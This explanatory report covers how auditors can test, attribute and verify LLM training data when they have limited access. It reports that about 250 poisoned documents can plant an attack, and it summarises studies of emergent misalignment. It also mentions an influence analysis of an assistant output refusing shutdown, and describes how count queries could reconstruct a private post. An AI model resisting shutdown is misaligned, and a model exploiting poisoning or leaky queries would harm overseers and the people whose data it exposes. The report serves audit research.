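An auditor with verified examples of unused texts can set a limit on false accusations, even if the membership score is poor. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, do this by comparing each suspect document with n unused ones, called the calibration set. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

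If 2 of 99 unused posts score at least as high as the suspect thread, p is 3/100. If the developer had not used the thread, its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so a p-value of 0.03 or less would occur at most 3% of the time. This holds only if the thread and the unused posts are comparable, but the auditor needs no other assumption about the scores.

An auditor who tests 1,000 unused posts with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 of them. Niu and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged documents that are unused. To keep this rate below q in a list of m documents, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the first r documents, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most r × q/m.

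With five posts and q = 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.60, the auditor flags the first two posts.

The table shows how many used documents this procedure found at q = 10%.

| Documents | Training | AUC | Used documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.755 | At most about 13% |
| Synthetic educational texts | Fine-tuning, 10 passes | 0.848 | Less than a third |
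| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, 2 passes | 0.970 | About 75% when half the collection was used, over 90% at higher shares |

A separate test of the whole collection was much more sensitive. When the developer had used half of a collection of 100 scientific papers, this test detected a difference almost every time, but the list of flagged papers included fewer than 10% of those used. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive, but not identify most of the papers used.

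So a document missing from the list may well have been used. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) addresses the opposite task of showing that a developer did not use a dataset. It compares how the audited model and several reference models rank texts by a variant of Min-K%.

The limit on false accusations weakens if the calibration set is unrepresentative. When Niu and colleagues put too many long answers into the medical calibration set, the share of false accusations exceeded 10% in collections where the developer had used only a tenth of the data.

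Verified examples of texts used in training also help, because the auditor can learn from them how to combine several weak signals. On the scientific papers, loss alone had an AUC of 0.534 and Min-K% had 0.544, while a combination fitted to labelled examples reached 0.760. Some of this gain might come from differences between the two groups of papers rather than from training. An auditor could check this with a classifier given only the text.

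A developer could give the auditor unused documents without sharing the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from all the data, then splitting off a random held-out set before training. To flag a single document out of 100 at q = 10%, its p-value must be 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 unused documents for comparison.

Correct labels matter even more than the number of documents. If 5 of 99 supposedly unused posts were in fact used, and all five score higher than the suspect thread, the thread's p-value can't fall below 6/100. A test at the 5% level will then not flag the thread, even if the developer used it. Ten times as many posts with the same share of wrong labels would barely help, since the minimum would still be 51/1,000. So a thousand documents whose status the auditor can verify may be more useful for these tests than a million labelled only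 by the developer.

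## Can behaviour be traced to its causes when training data are missing?

Even if a membership test shows that the developer in the painkiller case trained the model on the forum thread, the dangerous dose may have come from another document, such as a leaflet. To identify the likely source, the auditor needs data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output.

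The ideal experiment is to remove the thread from the corpus, retrain the model in the same way, and measure how much less often it recommends the dangerous dose. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of change as the natural ground truth for attribution. Nobody can retrain a large model for each of billions of documents, so researchers estimate the change.

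A toy model that predicts the average of its training data is small enough to retrain by hand. Suppose the data are ten 1s and 990 0s, so the prediction is 0.01. Each 1 could stand for a document with the dangerous dose, and the prediction could stand for the chance that the chatbot recommends it. Removing a 1 changes the average to 9/999, which lowers the prediction by about 0.00099. Removing a 0 changes it to 10/999, which raises the prediction by about 0.00001. A perfect attribution method would therefore give each 1 a score 99 times as large as that of a 0, with the opposite sign.

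### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the formula as

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m).

- z_m is the training example, and w_m is how much it counts in training: normally 1, or 0 if the developer removes it.
- φ is the behaviour, expressed as a number, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the dangerous dose.
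- θ* stands for the model's weights after training.
- ℓ(θ*, z_m) is the trained model's loss on the example.
- ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one example into the distance that the weights would move.

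The toy model has one weight, θ, which is also its prediction. Its loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)². At θ* = 0.01, the gradient of this loss is 0.01 − z, H is 1,000 (1 for each value), and the gradient of φ is 1. The influence of a 1 is therefore −(0.01 − 1)/1,000 = 0.00099, and the influence of a 0 is −0.00001. Removing an example reverses the sign, so the formula agrees with the retraining above.

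For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to analyse models with up to 52 billion weights. Another method, TRAK, compresses the gradients first, and some methods leave out H and compare the gradients directly. All of these methods need the model's gradients, so an auditor without white-box access must train a proxy model to stand in for the original.

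### Checking the scores against retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. Researchers retrain the model on, say, 50 random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict how strongly the retrained model will show the behaviour. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the predicted order of four retrained models is A, B, C, D and the true order is B, A, C, D, the LDS is 0.8.

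Researchers can also remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. Paulo and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts to give harmful answers about others. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%.

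Another test used an equal mix of good and bad advice. A safety classifier identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those the classifier ranked highest. An auditor who finds all the harmful documents may therefore not have found the ones that most affect the model's behaviour.

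For the largest models, nobody has checked influence estimates against actual retraining. Grosse and colleagues did not have the compute to retrain theirs, so they tested EK-FAC's estimates on a model with 810 million weights, against a mathematical stand-in for retraining that takes less compute.

### When the cause is not in the sample

Suppose the auditor of the toy model receives a random 10% of its training data. The chance that these 100 values include none of the ten 1s is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In that case, the auditor has correct influence scores for 100 zeros, but each zero slightly lowers the prediction, so none of them explains the 0.01. The ten 1s that caused it have no scores because they are missing from the sample.

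On average, the sample contains a single 1. The auditor can then identify it as a cause, but can't tell from its score how many others there are. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of ten, with a very wide margin of error.

Language models can depend on their data in a similarly uneven way. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential 1% of the text passages they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. For three outputs, including one in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the curve that best fitted the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation. The ordinary formula for a margin of error assumes a finite standard deviation, so an auditor who estimated total influence from a sample could not rely on that formula to calculate the estimate's margin of error.

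Other results from the same models are more encouraging for sampling. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage scored above 1, the level at which adding one copy would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. The model had apparently learned these outputs from many passages together. They estimated that, for most outputs, scanning about 5 million passages would find ten as influential as the top ten from a keyword search of the data. A sample can therefore show what kinds of text encourage a behaviour, even if it misses most of the individual documents.

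Tracing behaviour to its causes when training data are missing probably works better for skills than for facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in a model with 35 billion weights, documents varied less in how much they influenced answers to reasoning questions than answers to factual ones. A few documents could be responsible for a factual error such as a dangerous dose, and they could be among the missing data.

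### Proxy models

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the auditor has the training data but not the model. They trained various proxy models on the same data as a target model and calculated TRAK scores on each proxy. They compared these scores with the results of retraining the target on 50 random subsets of that data. The targets were an image classifier, a music generator and GPT-2, an early language model.

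| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Wider version | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer | Same design, 6 layers | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
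| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The table mostly supports the paper's conclusion that a proxy from the same architecture family works and a mismatched one fails, but sharing a family name doesn't guarantee that a proxy will work well. ResNet-18 did much worse than the deeper version of ResNet-9, although the two are about the same size. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. For language models, the smaller proxies did almost as well as one with exactly the target's architecture, but even that one had an LDS of only 0.17.

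Paulo and colleagues found a similar limit with newer language models. When they trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the two sets of influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Scores from another model still helped choose which examples to remove, but generally less than the model's own scores. Models from the same developer's family had no clear advantage.

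Small proxy models may also identify the wrong kind of document as influential. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant rejects a deal to be slightly harmful now in return for being more harmless later. The most influential passage for their smallest model shared only the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the answer, while the most influential passage for their largest model discussed how to design safe goals for an AI agent.

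Zhang and colleagues assume in every scenario that the external auditor has the full training data. They say that missing data would be a more serious problem for attribution than missing model access, because attribution scores individual examples and can't score absent ones. They justify the assumption partly by pointing to laws that require more openness about training data, such as the EU's AI Act. But the public summaries under that Act list sources, not individual documents, so an auditor can't use them to score examples.

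### Tests with planted facts

Researchers can test whether a method finds the right source by teaching a model facts that exist nowhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. They then used each method to rank the training documents. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N.

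With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's result fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but did not answer it reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. A keyword search did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. Real doses don't have unique names, so keyword search would do worse in the painkiller case.

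The usual loss is part of the problem because it gives little weight to what a model has learned well. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds loss, −ln[p/(1 − p)]. Once the model predicts the dose in a leaflet with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01, so the token for the dose contributes very little to the gradient. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

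The log-odds loss also helped on an older benchmark of facts. Retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest had lowered the model's accuracy by 8%, and with the new loss the drop was 40%.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) sets a harder test for keyword searches. Li and colleagues further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, along with reworded versions and decoys that kept an article's topic but lacked the facts needed to answer the questions. The best existing search methods put a true source among their top ten results 37.3% of the time on average. A ranker they trained on known pairs of answers and sources raised this to 52.2%. It succeeded 77.2% of the time for plain questions, but only 17.7% for indirect ones.

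The ranker searches a given collection and always returns the closest documents in it. If the auditor's sample lacks the only true source, the ranker returns only lookalikes. Li and colleagues caution that, even with the full corpus, a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not that it caused the answer.

### Disagreement between methods

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on several practical tasks and found that none was best at every task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether such methods agree with each other by comparing how 12 of them ranked 1,000 random training documents for seven fine-tuned language models. Between them, the methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, and shared words.

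Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and shared words.

In the painkiller case, one method might therefore trace the behaviour to the forum and another to the leaflet. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor can guard against this by naming the method before seeing any results, and by also reporting results from at least one method that uses a different kind of information.

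### Attribution to whole sources

An auditor may only need to know which source mattered more, the forum or the leaflets. A sample is better suited to this question, because the auditor can estimate a source's total influence by multiplying the average influence score of its sampled documents by the number of documents in that source.

Suppose the corpus has 200,000 forum posts and 5,000 leaflets, and the auditor scores 1,000 of each. The average influence on the log-probability of the dangerous dose is 0.000005 for a post and 0.00004 for a leaflet. The average leaflet has eight times as much influence as the average post, but the estimated totals are 1.0 for the forum and 0.2 for the leaflets because there are 40 times as many posts. If the posts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.00003, the 95% margin on the forum's total is about ±0.4. One extremely influential post outside the sample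 could still make this estimate far too low.

Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. If either of two identical leaflets is enough to teach the dose, removing one changes nothing, so both would score zero, even though removing both would eliminate the behaviour. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples that reflects whether they affect the behaviour in similar ways. In six tests on small models, this predicted the effect of removing a group substantially better than adding up scores did. However, a 1% sample of the training data contains only about 1 in 10,000 of the pairs.

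*Traceprop* (2026) attributes the decisions of models trained on tables to the tables' original sources. On records of 1.3 million loans, it used 50,000 at a time and had a precision of 0.67 for its first choice of source, compared with 0.62 for a simpler method. It also beat the simpler method on two other datasets, but did worse on a fourth, a single survey that the researchers had divided into "sources" afterwards. Every run on the loans used the same number of records, so the result does not show how much the missing records reduced accuracy.

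*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for scoring how much a sentence, a document or an author's entire work influenced a model's output. The method trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then measures how differently the two copies predict each training text. In a test on literary texts, the researchers removed the 20 to 100 highest-ranked passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained the model. It then predicted the original outputs worse than models retrained without the passages picked by three other methods. The test covered only four outputs. Since the method scores each text separately, an auditor with the model's weights could apply it to a sample of the training data.

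### Retraining on a sample

An auditor can train a new model on the sample, instead of using the scores, and see whether the behaviour recurs. The result should depend on whether the behaviour was caused by the proportion of the data that encourages it or by the number of documents that do.

The toy model's prediction depends on the proportion of 1s in its training data. If the data were a million values with 10,000 1s, nearly every model trained on a random 10% would predict between 0.0094 and 0.0106. With only ten 1s in 1,000 values, a random 10% still has the right proportion on average, but samples vary so much that about 35% contain no 1s, and a model trained on one of those predicts exactly 0.

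Suppose a second toy model answers "yes" if its training data contain at least five 1s, and "no" otherwise. Trained on all 1,000 values, which include ten 1s, it answers "yes". A random 10% sample has less than a 0.2% chance of containing at least five of those 1s, so a model trained on the sample would almost always answer "no".

Poisoning seems to resemble the second model, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough whatever the size of the corpus, while 100 were not. A 1% sample would keep two or three of the 250, so a model trained on it would almost certainly not learn the attack, though they did not test this. A sample would have to include more than 40% of the corpus to keep more than 100 of the poisoned documents on average.

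Experiments show directly that common behaviours recur when a model is trained on a random sample of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one model on 62,562 reasoning examples and another on a random quarter of them. The first averaged 69.5% accuracy and the second 69.0%. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a random 5% of their bad advice, about 295 examples, it became slightly more misaligned than a model trained on all of it. A random 20% of their half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice was also enough to reproduce the misalignment.

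Training on a random 1% of the bad advice, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment. But the model may have had too little training. Paulo and colleagues used batches of 16, so 59 examples allowed only four updates to the weights, and the learning rate was still rising because their schedule increased it gradually over the first ten. When they repeated the examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% hardly any. With a sample this small, the result depends on which examples the auditor gets.

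Many behaviours probably depend on both the number of relevant training examples and their proportion of the data. *Hubble* (2025) inserted the same texts, up to 256 times each, into a 500-billion-token corpus and a 100-billion-token subset of it. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less, so memorisation depended on more than the number of copies. *Hubble* did not test the effect of reducing the copies and the rest of the corpus together, as a random sample would.

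Hubble also showed that memorisation depends on when a text appears in training. A model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual. An auditor who retrains on a shuffled sample could therefore get a different result even if no relevant document were missing.

The size of the new model can also change the result. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the number of facts a model learns from a small source can change abruptly with the source's share of the corpus or the model's size. An auditor who can afford to train only a small model might therefore see no effect from a source that did affect the developer's larger model, even with the same data mixture. The amount of data can matter in a similar way. *Pretraining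 Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and Elazar, 2026) found that small language models learned a task from a large amount of task data but not from a small amount.

If the retrained model recommends the dangerous dose, the auditor still has to show that the sample caused this. The best control is a second model trained on the same sample without the suspected posts. One pair of models is not enough, because chance differences between training runs can look like an effect of removing the posts. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each set of examples they removed. This is practical for fine-tuning, but few auditors could pretrain a dozen models. If the retrained model does not reproduce the behaviour, the auditor has learned little, because the cause may be in the missing documents.

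### Retraining on a replica

A synthetic replica can be as large as the original corpus, so it can supply enough text for an audit. But a model trained on it learns from everything in it, including changes that a reader would consider unimportant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching bad advice between an advice-seeking format and a coding format, in either direction, significantly reduced misalignment, although the content stayed the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but that differences in answer length explained most of this effect.

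A replica can also change how often things are mentioned. In real text, a few names are very common and most are rare. When Chan and colleagues made all the names in their task data equally common, their models relied less on a name's frequency as a shortcut and learned the task sooner. If a generator evened out how often different drugs are named, a model trained on its text might likewise make different mistakes from the developer's model.

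If the retrained model lacks the behaviour, the replica may have lost the facts behind it, as the private replicas in *ContinuousBench* did. If the model shows the behaviour, the cause could be the generator, which can pass on its own traits through subliminal learning.

The auditor could measure these effects by having the developer run the same generator on a public corpus. Training one model on the public corpus and another on its replica would show how much the replacement alone changes the behaviour being audited. The auditor could then disregard any difference of that size in the real audit.

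## Can auditors plan on artificial data and run the analysis on the real corpus?

Statistical agencies use synthetic files that they don't fully trust. Researchers explore the synthetic file and write their analysis on it, and the agency then checks the result against the confidential records. This check measures the file's specific utility for the researcher's analysis.

*A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of check. A verification server compares the synthetic result with the confidential one and reports only how well they agree. A validation server runs the researcher's code on the confidential data and returns the actual results, usually after rounding or adding noise. Suppose the synthetic log from the painkiller case shows the chatbot recommending the dangerous dose 5 percentage points more often to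 Spanish-speaking parents. A verification server might report that the real gap is almost certainly above 2 points. A validation server would return the gap itself, perhaps 12 points.

### A verification server for federal pay records

Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification*, tried the whole arrangement on the personnel records of 3.5 million US federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They generated a fully synthetic workforce, one column at a time, and used it to estimate pay gaps between white employees and others of the same sex with similar ages, education, agencies and occupations. They then verified each gap in four steps:

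1. The researcher chooses a threshold, in this case a pay gap of 1%.
2. The server splits the real employees at random into 50 groups and runs the same regression in each.
3. It counts the groups in which the gap exceeds the threshold and adds Laplace noise to the count.
4. From the noisy count, it estimates the probability that a group of this size would show such a gap.

Each employee is in only one group, so changing one person's records changes the count by at most 1. With a privacy budget of ε = 1, the noise shifts the count by no more than 3 about 95% of the time, which is small enough to tell "nearly all groups" from "about half". A count of yes-or-no answers is much easier to protect than the regression itself, which had millions of rows and over 800 occupations. Barrientos and colleagues knew of no way to release a regression that large with differential privacy and little error.

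The table compares the results with those from the confidential file. The gaps show how much less each group earned than comparable white employees.

| Group | Gap in synthetic data | Estimated probability of a gap above 1% | Gap in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2.1% | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Asian men | 2.8% | 0.99 | 4.0% |
| Hispanic men | 1.4% | 0.99 | 2.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native men | 0.6% | 0.76 | 1.9% |
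| Black women | None | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Asian women | 1.1% | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| Hispanic women | 1.3% | 0.99 | 2.1% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native women | 0.9% | 0.97 | 2.7% |

The server confirmed the pay gaps for Black, Asian and Hispanic men. It also corrected the synthetic result for American Indian and Alaska Native women, which had put their gap below 1%. But the server only checks whether a gap is at least 1%. A researcher who stopped at verification would have known that Black men earned at least 1% less, but not that the synthetic data understated their gap by 1.5 percentage points.

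A researcher using only the synthetic data would have reported one trend over time in the wrong direction. In that data, Black women's pay caught up slightly with white women's after 2000. The server estimated the probability of an upward trend at 0.14, and the confidential data showed that Black women had fallen behind, from earning 0.3% more than comparable white women in 1988 to earning 1.4% less in 2011.

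The method needs a lot of data, because each group has to be large enough for its own analysis. If a log has only 200 conversations in Spanish, splitting the log into 50 groups leaves about four of them in each group. Weighted samples also need a different measure. *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Lin and Reiter, 2024) proposes one for totals and averages.

Even this modest analysis used a large privacy budget. For each sex, Barrientos and colleagues made 4 queries about overall gaps and 12 about trends, each at ε = 1. Under strict accounting, these add up to ε = 16, which would allow one person's records to change the probability of the combined answers by a factor of nearly nine million. Barrientos and colleagues instead applied the budget to each analysis separately, and acknowledge that this requires trusting users not to combine their answers to learn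 about individuals. They expect any reasonable overall budget to run out sooner than users would like.

### Validation of the Census Bureau's synthetic files

The US Census Bureau has offered validation for two synthetic files: the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which covers incomes and benefits, and the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which has 21 million records of business establishments from 1976 to 2000. From about 2007 to 2022, researchers could work on synthetic data on a server at Cornell University and send their code to the Bureau, where staff ran it on the confidential records.

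*Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, by Vilhuber (2024), who helped run the server, reports how closely the two sets of results agreed for six validation requests. For the four requests on the business file, the average overlap of the confidence intervals was 0.10, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.87. For the two on the income file, it was 0.39 and 0.49. Overlap also varied widely within a request. The request that averaged 0.10 included a coefficient with an overlap of 0.92. So an auditor can't conclude from one successful validation that the next one on the same file will succeed too.

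Roughly 300 people registered, but far fewer published anything based on the income file, and almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results. Vilhuber concludes that the files failed to replace the confidential data but were good enough to develop an analysis.

The Bureau gives similar advice. Its page *Analytic Validity* says that checking every relationship in the business file has not been feasible, and *Synthetic SIPP Data* strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the income file without validation.

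### Findings that nobody submits

Validation on the real data protects researchers from false findings, but it does little to uncover real relationships that don't show up in the synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty count 31 such relationships among 94 regression results from the income file, and only four false or reversed findings. A researcher who submitted only significant findings for validation would have caught the four errors but missed the 31 relationships.

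An auditor can avoid this by listing the questions before opening the synthetic file and submitting all of them, whatever the synthetic answers are. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a stricter version for deciding whether to release a synthetic file. The data holder fixes the analyses and the acceptable error for each before anyone opens a protected sample of real records. The test must also reject a file that the data holder chose in advance as a bad example.

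Asking many questions costs surprisingly little precision if the auditor fixes them beforehand. Suppose the answer to each of K questions is an average over n independent records, with values between −B and B. With a probability of at least 95%, every answer is within

B × √(2 ln(2K/0.05)/n)

of the truth. With 10,000 records and B = 1, the margin is 0.027 for one question and 0.041 for a hundred.

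This guarantee no longer holds if the auditor can keep inventing questions after seeing the answers. Opoku and Banahene also find that an attacker who can ask unrestricted questions can reconstruct the protected sample. With one of the methods they analyse, this takes about half as many questions as the sample has records.

In their own tests, the procedure approved one of 18 fits of machine-learning generators in the first round and none of 12 tables in the second. These tests used the generators' default settings and only 4,000 training rows, so better files might have passed. A failure also doesn't prove that a file is bad, because the protected sample may be too small to show that the file is good.

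Auditors who don't yet know what to ask have to do some exploring, and those who explore synthetic data should expect to discard many leads. In *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), four researchers explored synthetic data based on records from a lower-secondary school, then checked their findings against the real data. On average, only 36% held up, though this figure is very rough because it comes from four people and one small dataset.

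### A search of language-model training data

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for querying private data, and EleutherAI, the research group behind The Pile and Pythia, tested a similar arrangement on training text in 2024. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real documents, which it never saw. The evaluator wrote a search in Python and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI then reviewed the code, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents, and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

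The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about dangerous pathogens. Because this was a demonstration, they searched for three relatively harmless stand-ins: *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and influenza. Most of the documents came from public datasets, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a private collection with many documents about these organisms. The search used TF-IDF, which ranks a document higher if the search term appears often in that document but in few others.

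| Search term | Precision | Recall | Share of the collection returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.03% |

For "RSV", the search returned about 60 documents (0.03% of 200,000). With a precision of 0.11, about seven were relevant. With a recall of 0.60, those seven were 60% of all the relevant documents, so the collection had about 11 and the search missed about four.

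An auditor who received only the number of documents returned would therefore have overestimated the amount of material on RSV more than fivefold. The number for "subtilis" would have been about right, because the false positives and missed documents cancelled out, but the auditor could not have known which number to trust.

Mock data could not have revealed these error rates, because they depend on what the real documents contain. An evaluator can use mock documents to check that the text is in a column called "text" and that the program runs without crashing, but needs the real documents to measure how often authors write out "respiratory syncytial virus" in full or use "RSV" for something else, such as the Revised Standard Version of the Bible. OpenMined found that many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, which an evaluator with only mock data would have had little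 reason to expect.

OpenMined and EleutherAI could calculate precision and recall only because they knew which documents were relevant, and nobody would know that in a real audit. OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's performance independently before submitting it. In the painkiller case, the auditor could label a few thousand public forum posts and test the search on them, though the developer's corpus might contain different kinds of text.

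The developer could also help measure the errors on the real corpus. To estimate precision, it could let the auditor read a random sample of the returned documents. Recall is harder to estimate, because a random sample of the other documents would almost never include a relevant one. The auditor could instead write 100 posts with the dangerous dose, have the developer add them to a copy of the corpus, and see how many the search returns. This would measure recall only for posts similar to the planted ones.

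OpenMined says the search was good enough for its purpose, which was to find out whether the data contained the organisms. A single correct document answers that question, even if the other 59 are irrelevant. But someone has to read the documents to confirm that one is correct, and only EleutherAI could do that. The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run the approved code on the promised data, a problem OpenMined acknowledges.

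### Delays, limits and leaks

Manual review is slow. At the Census Bureau, validating a simple request takes at least seven business days, and staff accept uploads only twice a month. The Bureau also limits each project's output, and its page *Validating Results* warns users of the business file about "large delays" due to limited resources. In the Cornell server's early years, researchers usually got their results within weeks, but new privacy procedures later made the wait much longer.

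Much of the delay came from code that ran on the synthetic data and failed on the real data. Stanley and Totty blame missing files and different software versions. Vilhuber adds that some researchers had typed intermediate results from the synthetic data into their programs, so the code could not adapt to the real data. He recommends containers, which package an analysis with all the software it needs, so that anyone can test the analysis before it goes to the agency. Containers don't shorten the review of the output, which Vilhuber considers the most important bottleneck.

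Differential privacy could replace part of that review, since its guarantee does not depend on a person judging each result. The IRS (2024), the US tax authority, describes a prototype server that adds noise automatically to reduce the work for staff. For a corpus, this would suit counts best. With a total budget of ε = 10, an auditor could ask for 20 counts at ε = 0.5 each. The count of the 40 posts with the dangerous dose would usually fall between 34 and 46. After the twentieth count, the auditor would have to stop, even if there was an obvious follow-up to the last result.

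Without noise in the answers, harmless-looking queries can reveal private text. Suppose somebody knows that a post in the corpus contains the words "my daughter Ana was admitted to". They could ask how many documents continue with the name of each local hospital, then do the same for the next word. Each answer is only a count, but together the counts reveal the post. A reviewer might notice the pattern if one person sent all the queries, but probably not if several people split them.

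Reviewing the code also gives the developer advance notice of what the auditor is looking for. The developer could then fix only the faults the auditor asks about. Regulators could reduce this risk by having a third party review the code, but that party would need to know the data well enough to recognise a leak.

### Questions that come from reading documents

Ito and colleagues point out that random mock data work well for OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, because medical researchers usually start with a hypothesis. Mock data suit exploratory work much less. An auditor who plans to search the forum for "paracetamol" and a number of milligrams would miss the parent who wrote about "two spoonfuls of purple syrup". Nothing in the mock data would suggest searching for spoonfuls, but an auditor might think of it after reading a few hundred real posts. A small random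 sample of real documents is therefore valuable alongside the right to run queries, even if it is much too small to contain the dangerous posts.

Courts have gone further and let outsiders examine training data directly on machines the developer controls. In a northern California copyright case brought by authors against OpenAI, the two sides agreed on a protocol in September 2024. The authors' lawyers and experts could inspect the company's training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

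In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave The New York Times and other newspapers virtual machines for searching its training data. According to a letter the newspapers' lawyers filed with the court on 20 November 2024, they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the original folder structure and file names, and the newspapers said they had to redo much of the work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately. OpenAI replied that a change the newspapers had requested to the machine caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost. Auditors who work on a developer's machine should therefore negotiate the right to keep their own copies of their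 code and search logs, even if they can't take any documents.

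## How can an auditor check that the data supplied match the data used in training?

The formulas for random samples hold only if the sample is random and comes from the corpus the developer used in training. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hand-picked sample can look representative and still mislead an auditor. An honest developer can also make a mistake, such as sampling from a later, cleaner version of the corpus. The main safeguard is for the developer to commit to a corpus before anyone knows which documents the auditor will see.

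### Fingerprints and hash trees

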